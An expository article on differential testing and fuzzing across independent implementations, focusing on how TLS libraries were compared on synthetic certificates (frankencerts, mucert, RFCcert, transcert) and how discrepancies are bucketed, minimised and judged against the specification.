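# Differential testing and fuzzing across independent protocol implementations

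## Protocols, their implementations and the missing right answer

Differential testing finds faults in software by giving the same input to several programs that do the same job and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program may be wrong, and the tester can see this without knowing the right output. The method suits network protocols because most important ones have many independently written implementations. The inputs come from fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of generated, often malformed inputs.

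A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages between computers. The rules cover the format of each message, the order in which messages may be sent, and what each side does when it receives one. A specification is the document that sets out those rules. For internet protocols it is usually an RFC, part of the numbered series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards. An implementation is a program or library that carries out a specification. For example, OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS all implement TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects web traffic.

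A specification defines a program's external behaviour and leaves the code to the programmers. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), better known as RFC 5280, sets out a long algorithm for checking certificates and then allows any other algorithm that derives the correct result. Programmers have used that freedom to write libraries for different languages, licences and sizes of device. The IETF has also long valued independent implementations. Under *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011), a specification becomes a full Internet Standard only if at least two independent implementations interoperate and are widely deployed. The older rule, which the IETF's *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* set out to revise, required a report showing that at least two implementations from different code bases interoperated.

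### Certificates and the checks on them

A browser connecting to a website uses an X.509 certificate to check that the machine answering belongs to that site and not to an attacker in between. The certificate is a data structure that ties a name to a public key, and only the owner of the name should hold the matching private key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for such ties, signs the certificate digitally, and anyone who has the CA's public key can verify the signature.

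No client holds the public key of every CA. It starts from a short list of root certificates that it trusts outright, and reaches everything else through a chain in which each certificate vouches for the next. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, a 2014 study that tested TLS libraries on synthetic certificates, give a sample chain of three:

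| Certificate | Issuer | CA flag | Path length | Key usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root CA | Root CA | yes | no limit | sign certificates |
| Enterprise CA | Root CA | yes | 0 | sign certificates |
| www.enterprise.com | Enterprise CA | no | none | encrypt keys |

The client works down from the root. It begins with the root's name and public key, uses them to check the certificate below, and then takes the name and key from that certificate to check the one after it. Cooper lists the conditions that every chain has to meet, and the main ones are these:

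- Signature: the public key from the certificate above verifies the signature, and the issuer's name matches the name above.
- Dates: the current time falls within the certificate's validity period. The CA must also not have revoked the certificate, that is, withdrawn it early.
- CA flag: every certificate that signs another one carries a flag marking its owner as a CA. Without this check, the owner of any ordinary website certificate could sign a certificate for somebody else's site.
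- Path length: a CA certificate may limit how many further CAs can stand below it.
- Key usage: if a CA certificate lists the permitted uses of its key, signing certificates is among them.

The CA flag is stored in an extension, an optional field introduced in version 3 of the certificate format, so version 1 and 2 certificates cannot include it. A client must either establish by other means that such a certificate belongs to a CA, or reject it. The issuer can also mark any extension as critical. A client must reject a certificate if it does not recognise a critical extension, but it may ignore an unknown extension that is not marked critical.

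Path length is the check that most rewards a worked example. The client keeps a counter, which starts at the number of certificates below the root. In the sample chain that number is 2. After checking the Enterprise CA certificate, the client confirms that the counter is above zero, lowers it to 1, and then lowers it again to 0 because the certificate sets a limit of 0. The website's certificate comes last and signs nothing, so the client does not consult the counter again, and the chain passes. Now suppose that Enterprise CA creates a Branch CA, which signs the website's certificate instead. The counter starts at 3, falls to 2, and drops to 0 at the limit. Branch CA's certificate is not the last in the chain, so the client needs a counter above zero, finds 0, and rejects the chain. (A certificate that a CA issues to itself, for instance when changing keys, does not use up the allowance.)

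All this establishes only that the chain is sound. The client must still check that the certificate belongs to the site it wanted, since an attacker can easily get a valid certificate for a different domain. Saint-Andre and Salz's *Service Identity in TLS*, the 2023 specification for this hostname check, tells clients to compare the wanted name only with the names in an extension called subjectAltName. Older software also looked in the "Common Name", which the specification forbids because that field is essentially free text and its contents are ambiguous. Brubaker and colleagues found that some TLS libraries compare hostnames themselves, while others leave this to the application. A tester comparing two libraries therefore has to know which of them is supposed to check the hostname.

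### The TLS handshake

Certificate checking is one step in a longer exchange. Before two machines can send each other encrypted data over TLS, they go through a handshake, in which they agree on keys and the server proves its identity. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, gives the current specification, which in July 2026 replaced the earlier documents for both TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2. In a full handshake with certificates, the main messages come in this order:

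1. ClientHello. The client offers protocol versions and ciphers, and normally sends its half of a key exchange.
2. ServerHello. The server chooses among the offers and sends its own half. Both sides can now compute the same keys, and they encrypt every handshake message that follows.
3. EncryptedExtensions. The server settles the remaining options.
4. CertificateRequest. The server sends this only if it wants the client to present a certificate too.
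5. Certificate. The server sends its certificate, with the chain that supports it.
6. CertificateVerify. The server signs the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate, which proves that it did not merely copy the certificate from someone else.
7. Finished. The server sends a code computed from the whole handshake and a shared secret, so that the client can detect tampering.

The client replies with its own Certificate and CertificateVerify if the server requested them, and then sends its Finished. After that, application data can flow in both directions.

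The order of handshake messages matters for security. A client that skipped from EncryptedExtensions straight to Finished would have an encrypted connection to a server that had shown no certificate. Rescorla therefore requires a machine that receives a handshake message out of order to abort the handshake with an "unexpected_message" alert. But the same jump is legitimate when the two machines resume an earlier session, because a secret from that session already authenticates the server. Whether a program should accept a message depends on the messages before it, so a tester has to follow the whole exchange to predict the right response.

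### The oracle problem

A tester can record that a library accepted a certificate, but not tell from that record whether it should have. Testers call a way to decide this a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. A person with the specification can work out the answer for the Branch CA chain above in a few minutes, but can't do the same for a million strange certificates. Brubaker and colleagues point out that automating the job essentially means writing certificate validation again, which could introduce new bugs. Rejections raise another difficulty, because a library can reject a bad certificate but report the wrong reason.

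Developers usually rely on reference answers, outputs they know in advance to be correct. These take a lot of work to prepare, and the TLS libraries of 2014 had few. Brubaker and colleagues counted 64 test certificates in NSS, 44 in OpenSSL and nine each in CyaSSL and MatrixSSL, most of them differing only in a few fields such as the hashing algorithm or key size.

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if someone could in theory determine the correct output but would find it too hard in practice. Some programs fit this definition because people wrote them to find answers they didn't already know. Certificate validation is mostly non-testable in the second sense, because the rules settle most cases but nobody can apply them by hand at the scale that testing needs.

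Weyuker also noted that a tester can often recognise an output as wrong without knowing the right one. Fuzzing depends heavily on this. A fuzzer, the program that generates the inputs, can run for days unsupervised as long as some failures can be detected automatically, as crashes can. McKeeman (1998) wrote in *Differential Testing for Software* that "a crash is never the right answer." A tester doesn't need to know the protocol to see that a library that crashes on a certificate has a bug.

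A wrong acceptance gives the fuzzer no such signal. A library that omits the path length check will read the Branch CA chain, verify every signature and return "accept", as it would for a good chain. For a security protocol, a wrong acceptance is often worse than a crash, because it can let an attacker impersonate a bank, while a crash may interrupt a service.

One remedy that Weyuker discussed is the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification, whose outputs the tester compares with those of the first. Writing everything twice takes extra work, but for widely used protocols and programming languages, other people have already done it.

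### McKeeman's compilers

William McKeeman applied the idea to C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL in the 1990s, and called it differential testing. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. McKeeman and his colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their results. If the results differed, or if one of the systems crashed or looped indefinitely, he counted the test only as a candidate for exposing a bug, because somebody still had to examine it.

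Much of the work was producing useful test inputs. Random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, which splits text into words and symbols, though one such test crashed a compiler with a line too long for its memory buffer. Random strings are also poor tests of a certificate parser, because they are overwhelmingly unlikely to be readable as certificates. To get further into the compiler, McKeeman built test programs at seven levels of quality, from strings of characters through grammatically correct text to complete programs that follow the C standard and print their results. Interesting differences between compiled programs first appeared at the fourth level, where every variable was declared and every expression had a consistent type.

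Even the cruder levels turned up bugs. One compiler rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`, and another crashed on the number `1E1000`. Ten nested parentheses produced a false error message, a hundred crashed the compiler, and ten thousand crashed the server it was running on.

Two compilers can disagree and both be right, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open. For every difference it found, the system therefore generated the same program again with added checks for operations that break the standard's rules, and discarded the test if a check failed. It then shortened the remaining programs by deleting pieces and rerunning them, often more than 10,000 times, until 500 or 600 lines had shrunk to a few that a developer could read.

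Differential testing found new bugs every day it was in use at DIGITAL. Most were in other companies' compilers, but a significant number were in DIGITAL's own. McKeeman even proposed letting the majority decide which output was correct. He suggested running a million tests on competing compilers and counting how often each one failed. The developers of an outvoted compiler would then have to fix it or prove the majority wrong. But voting would miss any mistake common to all the compilers, as would his own system, which discarded every test on which they all produced the same output.

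People now ask AI models many questions that nobody has a reference answer for either. A tester could give the same question to several models and treat a difference between their answers much as McKeeman treated a difference between compilers. This would reveal less if the models often make the same mistakes, which is a serious worry if their developers trained them on much of the same text.

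## What a disagreement proves and how it is sorted

McKeeman could give every compiler the same C program and compare the results. Testing certificate libraries takes more preparation because, although they all read the same certificates, each has its own functions for loading one and its own way of reporting the result.

### From one input to one bug

A tester therefore writes a small program, called a wrapper or harness, around each library. The wrapper takes the input in a fixed form, calls the library and returns the result in a fixed form. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents look for disagreements between security libraries. Its wrappers return the accept or reject decision, any reason for a rejection, and any identity the library read from the message, such as a user name.

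A badly written wrapper can create disagreements, for example by leaving a check switched off in one library. Villa and colleagues therefore tested theirs on messages they knew to be good or bad. They also began each search with a valid message and confirmed that the libraries agreed on it before changing anything. Brubaker and colleagues followed the sample code in each library's documentation as closely as possible, since they expected application developers to do the same.

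The tester then normalises the outputs by translating them into a shared vocabulary and dropping details that do not matter. For example, one library may report an expired certificate with a number and another with a sentence. McKeeman's generated programs printed only a few digits of each floating-point number, because rounding differences did not interest him. Any bug that affects only the dropped digits goes unnoticed.

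The tester lists the outputs in a fixed order to form an outcome vector, such as accept, reject, reject. If the outputs are all the same, the tester discards the input. Otherwise the input is a discrepancy, and the tester groups it with others that produced the same vector. Brubaker and colleagues labeled these groups with error codes. A certificate that one client accepted (0), another rejected with code 34 and a third rejected with code 1 went into a group called 0-34-1.

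Differences need to be grouped because a fuzzer often triggers the same bug many times. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and D'Amorim, 2026) collected about 10,000 differences from four JavaScript engines in 48 hours, then grouped them by the engines' exit codes and then by the wording of the output. A reviewer can then look at one example per group, though a novice may still need more than 30 minutes for each.

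Buckets do not correspond one-to-one with bugs. One bug can produce several vectors, depending on what else is unusual about the input. Brubaker and colleagues, for example, traced 208 vectors to 15 root causes. Unrelated bugs can also produce the same vector. *InSPECtor* (2026), which tested machine-readable descriptions of processor instructions, reports its discrepancies and the root causes it fixed as separate figures because merging duplicates requires manual work.

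Before studying a discrepancy, the tester runs the same input again. Chai assembles each message from a fixed recipe, so the bytes are identical every time, and if the disagreement disappears, one of the libraries must have behaved randomly. The tester then shortens the input, as McKeeman did with his C programs. Each recipe consists of a valid message and a list of changes to it, and the system permanently drops a change only if the outcome vector stays the same without it. Suppose only one library accepts a certificate with an odd serial number, an unusual extension and a start date in the future. If the disagreement remains without the odd serial number and the extension, but disappears with a normal start date, it depends on the start date.

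Someone still has to find the cause of a disagreement, usually by reading source code. *VUPER* (2026), a study of parsers for a compact binary message format, shortened this work by making its own formally verified parser report an error code for each kind of fault. The codes reduced thousands of discrepancies to a set of root causes. To confirm a suspected cause, the researchers built a minimal message with a single fault, such as a number outside the permitted range, and checked how each parser handled it.

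### What follows from disagreement and from agreement

If two libraries give different outputs for the same input, they cannot both match the output that the specification requires, so at least one library is wrong. This holds only if the specification allows a single correct output for that input and both libraries are supposed to do the same job. These conditions do not always both hold for the hostname check.

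If two libraries disagree and the only possible outputs are accept and reject, exactly one library is wrong. When more outputs are possible, both can be wrong. For example, a certificate chain may exceed a path length limit while one library reports an expired certificate and the other an unknown issuer.

The same reasoning applies to any number of libraries. If *k* out of *n* accept a certificate and the rest reject it, then either all *k* are wrong or all *n − k* are. When one library out of twelve accepts, either 1 or 11 libraries are faulty, and it is impossible to tell which from the disagreement alone.

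Testers usually assume that the one implementation that disagrees is wrong, because otherwise eleven teams must have made the same mistake. Villa and colleagues treat a small accepting minority as a strong sign of a flaw in those few libraries, while an even split leaves the question open. The reliability of majority voting depends on how often independently written programs fail on the same input. For compilers, it has looked very reliable. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared C compilers on random programs for three years and never saw a majority give the wrong result, or even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Their explanation was that most compiler bugs lie in the stages that work on an internal form of the program, and that these forms vary a lot between compilers.

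That record does not carry over to certificates. Each of Yang and colleagues' test programs printed a number computed from its variables, and there were so many possible wrong numbers that two faulty compilers would rarely produce the same one by accident. A certificate library can give only one wrong verdict, so two libraries that both get a certificate wrong will always agree with each other, even if their bugs are unrelated.

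Agreement alone does not prove that the libraries are correct, because they may share a mistake, as McKeeman's compilers could. *SPECA* (2026), a study of software for the Ethereum blockchain, states this limit formally. Differential testing finds an input on which two implementations differ, whereas an auditor looks for an implementation that violates a requirement. Such a violation can exist even when no two implementations differ.

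### Three libraries and four certificates

The following example is invented, but Brubaker and colleagues found real libraries behaving in each of the ways it shows. The last column gives the verdict the specification requires.

| Certificate | Library A | Library B | Library C | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not valid until next month | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| CA certificate in last place, below a path length of 0 | reject | accept | reject | accept |
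| Key identifier that points to a different CA | accept | reject | reject | either |
| Issued by a CA whose key may not sign certificates | accept | accept | accept | reject |

The majority is right about the certificate that is not yet valid, and Library A has a bug. PolarSSL had the same bug in 2014. It ignored start dates, while every other library and browser in the comparison rejected certificates that were not yet valid.

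The last certificate belongs to a CA but signs nothing in this chain, so the path length limit does not apply and only Library B has read the rule correctly. Deciding by majority vote would therefore lead to a bug report against Library B. Among the real libraries and browsers, only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted a chain like this, and MatrixSSL did so because of a bug that made it ignore path lengths.

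The key identifier extension helps a client choose the right key when a CA has several. Brubaker and colleagues judged the differences in how libraries treat it to be benign, because the standard leaves some choices to the programmer. The outcome vector in this case is accept, reject, reject, the same as for the certificate that is not yet valid. A tester who examined only one example with that vector might pick the harmless one and miss the security hole.

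In 2014, GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL all failed to check whether a CA's key was allowed to sign certificates. Comparing only those three would have missed the problem, because they all accepted the same invalid certificates. It came to light because OpenSSL, PolarSSL and NSS rejected them. Adding just one library that makes the check to the first three would also have exposed the problem, but a majority vote would then have gone three to one against the correct library.

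### Choosing what to compare

The bucket in the example is mixed because the tester compared only verdicts. Libraries B and C might report "not yet valid" for one certificate and "issuer not found" for the other, so comparing reasons for rejection as well would put the two in separate buckets. Comparing reasons also exposes a library that rejects a bad certificate for the wrong reason.

But comparing the reasons that libraries give for rejecting a certificate adds noise. Most of the TLS libraries that Brubaker and colleagues tested returned a single error even when a certificate had several faults, so two correct libraries that run the same checks in a different order will give different reasons. Some libraries return only a generic error, which cannot be compared. The researchers therefore limited this comparison to browsers and four libraries, and sorted the outputs into a few categories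 such as "expired" and "invalid issuer".

Comparing parsed values can reveal problems that comparing verdicts misses. Two libraries may both accept a signed login message but read different user names from it, which could let an attacker log in as somebody else. To compare values, the tester has to extract them from each library in a common format, and that step can also fail. *VUPER* had each parser's own software convert its results to JSON, a text format. A bug in the conversion could make a correct parser look wrong, and the researchers had to remove such cases by hand. Other false positives came from leftover padding bits in fields that measure their length in whole bytes but hold data packed bit by bit. False positives made up between 0.5% and 10.2% of the discrepancies saved in four sets of results.

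A tester can also compare running time and memory use. One compiler in McKeeman's tests took twenty minutes to compile the expression `1 >> INT_MAX`, a fault that the compiled program's output would not show. Running times vary between runs, so the tester has to set a threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but hides moderate slowdowns.

### Avoiding permitted differences or sorting them out

The key identifier in the example is a permitted difference, a discrepancy in which the specification allows both answers. C has many. Its 1999 standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, which leave a program with no defined meaning. It also describes 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated.

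Yang and colleagues avoided the problem with Csmith, a generator that writes only programs with a single meaning under the standard. It rules out some hazards by construction, for instance by initializing variables close to where it declares them. It avoids others by analysing the program as it writes. Before adding an expression like `p + func()`, Csmith checks whether `func` might change `p`. If so, the result would depend on which part the program evaluates first, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. It also wraps risky arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow when the program runs. Any difference between two compilers' outputs therefore means that at least one compiler has a bug.

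The method found more than 325 bugs, at a rough cost of under $1,000 each, including salaries. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. A version of the GCC compiler that shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 into code that reported 1 as larger.

Csmith makes a disagreement clearer evidence of a bug by generating a narrower range of programs. It generates no strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions, so it can't find bugs in how compilers handle them. It is also rather poor at finding places where a compiler fails to support the standard, because it concentrates on the later stages of compilation. Its programs still depend on some choices that the standard leaves to compilers, such as the width of an integer, so the researchers could compare only compilers that had made the same choices.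 The automatic tools then available for shortening failing programs tended to introduce undefined behaviour as they deleted code, which left the shortened program with no correct output.

A security tester can't exclude malformed and contradictory certificates, because these are often the dangerous ones. But there is usually still only one correct response to an invalid certificate, which is to reject it. Brubaker and colleagues could therefore generate certificates freely and examine the differences between implementations afterwards. Only a few of those differences were benign.

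Disagreements are much harder to sort in JavaScript. For example, when a script requests the source text of a certain kind of function, the engines in Chrome and Firefox leave out the function's name and Safari's includes it, and the standard allows both. To filter out this one difference, an expert has to find the code responsible, look up the rule, run more code to confirm they read the rule correctly, and write a filter. There are thousands of such variations, and the filters need updating whenever the language changes.

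Srinivasan and colleagues used AI models that can search the standard and run code in the engines to sort disagreements. Their system recognised 37 of 44 known bugs from an earlier study, and about three quarters of those in two other collections. A tester who relied on it would therefore discard a sizeable share of the real bugs the fuzzer had found. The system also reported 24 of 136 harmless differences as bugs. *CornerCase* (2026), a tool for testing protocol implementations, uses a model more cautiously. The model scores each discrepancy from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be a real bug, so people can start with the highest scores, and the tool keeps all the original test information.

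Discarding differences that a specification permits can be a mistake. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) started from gaps in mobile network specifications and ran two independent implementations on the cases that the text left open. The implementations behaved differently in 60 groups of cases across six protocols. One gap concerned a message that names a data session that is no longer active, which can easily happen in a live network. Neither implementation violates the specification, which needs a rule for this case. Villa and colleagues keep ambiguities as one of their four classes of discrepancy because an application may rely on a check that its library is free to omit.

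### Comparing two versions of one program

In industry, differential testing often means comparing a new version of a program with the old one. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) examines this practice at Google through a survey of 117 engineers, five interviews and the logs of 2,104 tests. The engineers run both versions on the same input, often a sample of real production data, and compare the outputs.

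When the comparison is between an old and a new version of the same program, a difference shows that the new code changed the program's behaviour, which may be what the programmer intended. If the outputs match, the program still behaves as before on those inputs, including any old bugs. The comparison is a good test of whether a change has broken something unexpected, but a weak test of whether either version follows a specification, because the two share most of their code and so most of their mistakes. One engineer called it the only sane way to check that a change had not affected any of more than 100 other features in Google Search.

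Fifty-eight percent of respondents rated the usefulness of these tests at 8 or higher on a ten-point scale. The most common complaint, made by 66 respondents, was that the tests took too long, and 24 said their team's most important test ran for more than two hours. Comparing the outputs took up 63% of the running time in tests that finished within half an hour.

Around 50 respondents complained of flaky results, which changed from run to run because of things like a slow network or a change in outside data. When one team compared a program with itself, the test reported a significant regression. The replay step that Chai uses would catch some of these flaky results, but it is much harder to keep conditions constant for a large production system than for a certificate library.

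The engineers also lacked a clear pass or fail result. At least 93,921 of the 282,423 runs in the logs ended with differences, and a person had to judge whether they were intended. When a deliberate change affects every line of the output, it is easy to overlook a single line that a bug made wrong. One respondent's team put a lot of effort into getting a clear signal from its tests and found that this required detailed knowledge of the product.

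## Certificate validation: comparing TLS libraries on synthetic certificates

TLS libraries mostly come from separate teams but should all apply the same rules to a certificate, so a disagreement between two of them is much better evidence of a bug than a disagreement between two versions of one program. In 2014 Brubaker and colleagues tested eight such libraries against one another. Theirs was the first large-scale test of certificate validation, and later studies usually compare their results with it.

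### Building certificates from parts

The first problem was obtaining suitable test certificates. A certificate is a nested binary structure in which each element begins with its type and length. A library rejects random bytes while parsing this structure, before it checks dates or CA flags. Libraries can parse real certificates, but these contain few of the odd combinations that an attacker might try.

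Brubaker and colleagues wanted certificates that a library could read but that broke the rules in unusual ways. They scanned the internet for machines that accept secure web connections and collected 243,246 different certificates. Even these had some oddities: 23.5% had already expired, and 437 gave their version as 4, although no version 4 exists. The researchers cut the certificates into parts and assembled the parts into new ones, which they called frankencerts. Their program built each one as follows:

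1. It took each ordinary field, such as the validity period or the owner's name, from a different randomly chosen certificate.
2. It generated a new key, and it copied the issuer's name from the certificate above. With the wrong issuer, every library would have stopped there and checked nothing else.
3. It added between 0 and 10 extensions. For each one it picked a type at random and then one of the values that the scan had found for that type. A value that occurred once was as likely to be chosen as one that occurred thousands of times.
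4. It flipped the critical flag of each extension with a probability of 5%.
5. It signed the result with the key of the certificate above.

Repeating these steps gave a chain of up to three frankencerts below a root certificate. The researchers created the root and set every library to trust it, because otherwise the libraries would have rejected every chain for having an unknown issuer. They also replaced some extension values with random data in the correct format, sometimes including a null character. C programs treat a null character as the end of text, so a badly written one might read only the part of a value before it.

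### What the libraries disagreed about

The whole system was a 367-line Python script. It took 25 seconds to run 200 certificates through all the libraries, so the full run of 8,127,600 would have taken about twelve days on one computer, but the researchers used three.

Fewer than 1% of the certificates caused a disagreement. The study reports 62,022 that did, but the true number may be higher because the script kept at most 512 per bucket. These certificates fell into 208 buckets, which the researchers traced to 15 root causes by reading the source code. The summary table lists 16 problems, 12 of which no certificate in the original scan would have triggered. Testing the libraries only on real certificates would therefore have missed most of the problems.

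One of the worst faults involved version 1 certificates, which cannot include the CA flag. MatrixSSL checked the flag only on version 3 certificates and accepted older ones without this check. As a result, anyone with an ordinary version 1 certificate from a trusted CA could issue certificates for any website, and MatrixSSL would accept them.

GnuTLS had the same hole for a subtler reason. Its developers meant to accept version 1 certificates only as roots. One setting, on by default, allowed version 1 roots. Another, which was off, would have banned all version 1 CA certificates. After accepting the root, the code switched off the first setting, but the function that validated the rest of the chain checked only the second. Because the ban was off, that function skipped the CA check for every version 1 certificate. The 51 test certificates that came with GnuTLS were all version 3, so they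 could not have exposed the error.

MatrixSSL ignored the path length limit, so it would have accepted the Branch CA chain described earlier. Ordinary web traffic would rarely exercise this check, because only 17 certificates in the scan set a limit. MatrixSSL, GnuTLS and CyaSSL all ignored name constraints, an extension that restricts a CA to certain domains. If the root's owner allows Enterprise CA to issue certificates only for names under enterprise.com, an attacker who steals Enterprise CA's key can still make a certificate for google.com, and any program built on MatrixSSL will accept it.

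The researchers had planned to include a ninth library, cryptlib, until they found that it did not verify certificate chains. Its source code had only a comment where the check belonged, to the effect that "most users outside of web browsing don't go for the commercial CA racket."

These findings all concern long-outdated versions of the libraries. GnuTLS fixed the version 1 bug in release 3.2.11, and CyaSSL's developers promised to fix every reported problem in version 3.0.0. PolarSSL has since become Mbed TLS, and CyaSSL has become wolfSSL. The 2014 results show what kinds of bug the method can find, but they can't be used to judge which library is safe today.

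### Warnings that hid a worse problem

A browser that rejects a certificate usually shows the reason and often lets the user continue. An expired certificate usually means that an administrator forgot to renew it, and many users click past the warning. But an untrusted issuer means that the browser can't verify that it is connected to the real site rather than to an attacker.

Brubaker and colleagues made certificates with every combination of three faults (expiry, an untrusted issuer and a wrong hostname). Because they knew what was wrong with each certificate, they could judge each browser's response without comparing it with other browsers' responses. When a certificate was both expired and from an untrusted issuer, Safari 7 and the Linux version of Chrome 30 reported only that it had expired. An attacker running a malicious Wi-Fi access point could therefore present a homemade, recently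 expired certificate for gmail.com, and the user would see only the milder warning about expiry.

Chrome had this problem because NSS, the library it used on Linux, returned only the expiry error even when an expired certificate had other faults. NSS's developers replied that an application can request a full list of errors, as Mozilla's products do, but an application developer may not know that the list exists. Comparing only whether each program accepted or rejected the certificate would not have exposed the problem, since every program correctly rejected it.

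### False alarms and missed bugs

The study states that "differential testing has no false positives." This is true in the sense that if one library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, the two must implement validation differently. But a developer who receives a bug report wants to know whether the library is wrong, and by that standard the study does have false positives. The researchers judged the differences over key identifiers to be benign. They also found no security risk in either accepting or rejecting a version 1 certificate that includes a CA flag, which the version 1 format does not allow. These two kinds of difference account for three of the 16 problems in the summary table.

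Some of the other differences were deliberate. GnuTLS once checked whether a certificate's key usage was correct, but its developers removed the check after users complained that it rejected certificates they relied on. They also declined to reject certificates with unknown critical extensions, because a company could then stop GnuTLS from accepting its certificates by adding a critical extension of its own. Both decisions violate RFC 5280, so the tests correctly flagged them.

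Unlike the other libraries, MatrixSSL left date checks to the application, so it could accept an expired certificate before validation was complete. The researchers tested it with the library's sample application, which checked the day of expiry but ignored the hour, and used local time instead of the time zone in the certificate. MatrixSSL's results did differ from those of the other libraries, but the fault was partly in the sample code.

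The paper notes that the method can't find a bug in code that no frankencert reaches, such as the code for an extension that never appeared in the scan. In early 2014, other people found a serious bug in GnuTLS that treated certain parsing errors as successful validation, which let an attacker impersonate a server. Only a malformed certificate could trigger it. Frankencerts are always well formed, which gets them past the parser but makes them useless for testing it, so all 8 million of them missed the bug.

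Differential testing also does not reveal a mistake that all the libraries share. In a separate check of key sizes, all eight libraries accepted RSA keys of only 512 bits, so comparing their results would not have exposed the problem. Among the browsers tested, only Opera warned that such a key was weak.

### Using coverage to choose certificates

More than 99% of frankencerts produced no recorded disagreement. In *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Chen and Su (2015) tried to make each certificate more likely to reveal one. Their tool, mucert, starts with 1,006 certificates from the earlier study and gradually improves the set. At each step it changes one certificate, for example by rewriting a date or adding an extension from another certificate. Then it measures coverage, here the number of lines of OpenSSL's code that the whole set exercises.

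If coverage rises or stays the same, mucert keeps the change. If coverage falls by *d* lines, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as *d* grows. In the paper's worked example, the probability is e^(−0.033*d*), which is 0.52 for a loss of 20 lines and 0.37 for a loss of 30. Accepting occasional losses keeps the set changing after coverage has stopped rising.

The mucert paper compares mucert with frankencerts and two simpler methods on six libraries and three browsers. One simpler method kept every change, and the other, a greedy method, kept only changes that raised coverage. Each program's result was recorded only as acceptance or rejection, so the nine programs could disagree in at most 2⁹ − 2 = 510 ways.

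| Method | Certificates | Discrepancies | Different outcome vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankencerts | 1,006 | 20 | 5 |
| Frankencerts | 100,000 | 2,747 | 13 |
| Random changes | 1,006 | 235 | 4 |
| Greedy changes | 1,006 | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| mucert (range over four settings) | 1,006 | 108 to 289 | 17 to 28 |

The greedy method reached the same coverage as mucert but found almost no disagreements, so coverage alone can't explain mucert's success. Two certificates can run the same lines of OpenSSL and still make the other libraries disagree, so it helps to keep producing new certificates after coverage stops rising.

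Mucert's best result revealed about twice as many distinct disagreements as 100,000 frankencerts, which revealed 13 on the same software. Chen and Su say that 1,000 of their certificates reveal three times as many as 8 million frankencerts, but this overstates the gain because the frankencert figure comes from 2014 tests of older library versions. Those tests found 208 distinct disagreements, or 9 when only acceptance and rejection are counted.

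Mucert is also much slower at producing certificates. Generating 100,000 frankencerts took about six minutes, while mucert's fastest run took two hours and its slowest hit a four-day limit. The extra time is worthwhile if running the tests is the slow part, as it is with browsers, which needed up to 1.4 seconds per certificate in the 2014 tests.

Some of the disagreements came from comparing different operations. To test browsers, the researchers imported certificates into the browsers' certificate managers, assuming that the browsers would validate them during import. Chrome accepted all but two of the 357 certificates reported to developers. Chrome's security team explained that manually importing a certificate is a way to mark it as trusted, so Chrome deliberately skips validation.

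The researchers had not found any attack that used the disagreements, and thought most of these disagreements were more likely to cause compatibility problems. Developers still made changes. Mbed TLS began to reject certificates that contain the same extension twice, which RFC 5280 forbids. OpenSSL's team replied that many certificates break the rules and that it could reject them only when the violation clearly affected security.

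### Starting from the rules

Frankencerts and mucert both start with existing certificates and change them without regard to the rules. RFCcert, a tool that Cong Tian's group first published in 2018, instead extracts rules from the RFCs, many of which are marked by words such as "must" and "should". It then builds each certificate to follow or break one rule.

Unlike the other generators, this approach lets the tester know the right answer before running any library if a certificate breaks a rule that requires rejection. The patent *RFC-directed differential testing method of certificate validation in SSL/TLS implementations* describes comparing each library's verdict with the one the RFC requires and calculating the percentage that match. This comparison would reveal a mistake common to every library, because the reference answer comes from the RFC rather than from a vote among the libraries.

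RFCcert requires the work of turning RFC prose into rules. Nie, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Coverage-directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, extended RFCcert's list and counted 459 rules in RFC 5280 alone. They point out that RFCcert can miss a rule that doesn't contain "must" or "should", or one that the RFC spreads over two passages. It also tests each rule separately, although some faults appear only in combinations. For example, a certificate may have the CA flag set but lack permission to sign other certificates. Testing how the two fields interact takes at least four certificates, one for each combination.

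### Exploring new paths through the code

Nie and colleagues built a tool called transcert, which also uses the coverage of OpenSSL but in a different way from mucert. It groups certificates by the number of lines and branches that each one exercises, and it records which groups a change can lead to. For each group it then calculates a score:

potential = number of different groups reached from this one ÷ number of changes tried on its certificates

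A group's potential is 0.6 if ten changes to its certificates have led to six different groups, and 0.1 if fifty changes have led to only five. Transcert mostly picks certificates from groups with high potential, because changing them is more likely to exercise OpenSSL's code in a new way.

An evaluation on five libraries compared transcert with frankencerts, RFCcert and NEZHA, a general fuzzer that keeps a new certificate only if it produces a combination of outputs not seen before. The evaluation counted different outcome vectors, which included error messages, unlike Chen and Su's.

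| Method | Vectors after 10,000 steps | Vectors after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Frankencerts | 6 | 6 |
| NEZHA | 49.7 | 40 |
| transcert | 70.9 | 31 |
| RFCcert (89 certificates in total) | 10 | not tested |

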